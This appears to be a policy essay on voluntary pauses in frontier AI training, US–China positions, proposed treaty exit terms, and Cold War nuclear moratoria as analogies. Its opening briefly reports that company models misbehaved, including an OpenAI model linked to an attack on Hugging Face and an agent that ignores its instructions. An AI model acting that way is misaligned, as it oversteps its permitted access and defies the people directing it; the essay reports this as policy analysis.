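All of these pauses except Anthropic's in November followed misbehaviour by the company's own models. A developer whose models misbehave has selfish reasons to stop. By September, state attorneys general had opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and customers may not want an agent that ignores its instructions. OpenAI has said that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, so a company can evidently stop despite competition. But the reasons the companies gave concerned their own systems and standards, and there is no sign that OpenAI stopped because it had promised other companies or governments that it would.

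Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain by self-interest. Amodei wrote that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted it, and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for its model weights. He will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied in January. He calls the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report). Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and about 15% of a nine-month one. The company is also moving more than 100 extra employees to safety work.

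The delay probably hurt Anthropic less than these figures suggest. UA.News, a Ukrainian news site, reports that smaller research projects continued and that Amodei expects them to recover part of the lost time. Anthropic was also setting up new computing systems to protect its weights, which might have delayed the run anyway. Investors also didn't punish the delay. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, though possibly for other reasons, since a broker recommended them the same day.

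A promise to pause can't explain the November delay either, because Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge in February and announced the delay only after it had begun. Reputation may still have mattered, since Amodei had spent the autumn telling the industry to slow down and would have looked hypocritical if he had hurried.

Amodei also says Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on stronger models. According to UA.News, he wants the law to require all leading developers to wait about 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long, which gives a rough idea of how far the company will go alone.

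### Washington and Beijing

American officials have rejected a pause, mainly because they say China would not join it. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September. President Trump responded to Amodei's essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Slowing would also put a lot of money at risk. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI.

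Yet the same administration had used export controls that summer to make Anthropic suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. It can stop a company when it wants to, but it refuses a general slowdown that China might not match.

The Chinese reaction to Amodei was also hostile, with Global Times accusing him of trying to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly. The accusation had some basis. Besides coordination with China, he called for continued restrictions on selling it advanced chips, and for any slowdown to leave the United States and its allies ahead (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Chinese officials have little reason to accept a slowdown on those terms.

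Before Amodei's essay appeared, China's state broadcaster CCTV had set out two conditions for talks about AI. The two sides should separate security threats from technological competition, and the United States should first show that its rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged Bessent to accept the first condition and define with China which threats would justify slowing down. It thought American audits and investigations already met much of the second. In September the two governments agreed on a channel for incidents but announced nothing about pacing. Bessent may be right that China would refuse to pause, but neither government has publicly made an offer that would test this.

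### A treaty, voluntary pacing or neither

Supporters of a verified treaty think a country that restrained itself alone would soon lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Governments that wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months would therefore have to restrict some research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice the American lead and useful applications of AI.

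Supporters of voluntary pacing want to start with what companies can do now. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026)). Amodei considers a full stop infeasible, and undesirable too, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice.

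Amodei is not a neutral judge of how well this works, but OpenAI did promise, within days of Anthropic, to admit embedded evaluators. Copying a six-week delay is a much larger sacrifice, and Altman has told his staff that some developers may refuse to slow down. Competition law also makes it harder for developers to slow down jointly without government backing. Amodei and Altman both want governments involved eventually, so for them voluntary pacing is partly a way to gain time. Amodei wants legislation that could block the training of models above certain levels of ability if safety has not kept up.

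On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggested another kind of limit, a cap on how capable AI may become relative to people, which would rise as safety methods improve. Such a cap needs a measure of capability that can be compared across rival developers. UA.News reports that OpenAI proposed *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but that Pachocki concedes developers calculate it differently.

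IFP, an American think tank, makes a more cautious proposal. It wants the US government to use its talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare methods of verification, so that governments could choose to slow down later without committing to it now.

Others oppose any slowdown. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, disagrees with Amodei and Altman, but he has a financial interest, since Nvidia would sell fewer chips if they got their way. Bessent's objection, that China could take the lead, is stronger because it doesn't depend on who profits. A treaty with verification would meet that objection if China signed, but voluntary pacing by American companies would not.

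### The nuclear testing moratorium

From 1958 to 1961 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused nuclear weapons testing without any inspections to check that they had stopped. On 31 October 1958 they began talks in Geneva on a test ban and agreed not to test in the meantime. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November. President Eisenhower said this released the United States from its promise, but he continued to keep it. At the end of 1959 he declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to announce any test beforehand. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would not test unless the West did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

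On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962, partly because President Kennedy hesitated.

The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev told scientists of his decision to resume testing on 10 July 1961, seven weeks before announcing it. During the pause, American scientists at Los Alamos carried out about 35 experiments that released nuclear energy equivalent to less than a pound of TNT. Nobody had defined a test precisely enough to settle whether these counted as tests. But the lists of tests that both governments later published show no ordinary nuclear explosion by either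 of them from early November 1958 until September 1961.

The moratorium held for almost three years, longer than its reputation suggests. It failed because the Soviet government came to want new tests more than American restraint, and because it could prepare in secret. Kennedy concluded in March 1962 that the United States should "never … offer again an uninspected moratorium". The following year the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

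Developers that paused training would face the same temptation to prepare. They could keep buying chips, collecting data and running small experiments, then resume training faster than a rival that had stopped that work as well. A large training run would also be harder to detect than a Soviet nuclear test, since it produces no fallout or shock wave.

### The initiatives of 1991

Unverified restraint lasted longer when the parties no longer wanted what they were giving up. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same, without negotiating a treaty or asking for inspections. President Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October, and President Boris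 Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. By July 1992 the United States had finished bringing its weapons home. Together the two countries withdrew thousands of warheads.

The Soviet Union was collapsing, and both governments feared losing control of the tactical nuclear weapons scattered among its republics. The American army and navy also had little use left for theirs. Both governments therefore gave up much less than a leading AI developer would by pausing development. Russia's later conduct is hard to assess, because no other country has the right to count its tactical warheads. Russia said in the 2000s that it had almost finished carrying out its promises, but the United States has since accused it of keeping some kinds of weapon that it promised to eliminate.

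### How a pause should end

In 1961, Khrushchev announced the end of the Soviet pause in nuclear testing only two days before the first new test. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how governments could write better terms for ending a limit on AI. It assumes NATO's members and China have agreed to cap training compute, while some countries outside the agreement might catch up. The treaties it surveys, mainly on weapons and the environment, mostly cover how a single state can leave. None sets specific conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has served its purpose.

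Exit terms affect whether governments join an agreement. A government that expects its view of AI to change quickly will hesitate to sign an agreement it can't leave, and if it does sign, it may cheat instead of withdrawing. It may also object to letting a council of experts decide when the danger has passed, because the council might be more cautious than the government. But if members can leave at once, they can't safely rely on each other's restraint. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it gives developers a reason to spend the final months preparing to race.

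Finke recommends an initial period of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to build one. In a sample of 86 agreements, about 70% required longer notice. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

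The companies' pauses had much looser terms. Anthropic will review its delay in January, but it will judge for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. Amodei's published account of the delay sets no notice period before training starts. Anthropic could publish the standard it wants its safeguards to meet and have METR confirm when they meet it. That would reveal little about the model, and other developers would at least know what they were being asked to match.
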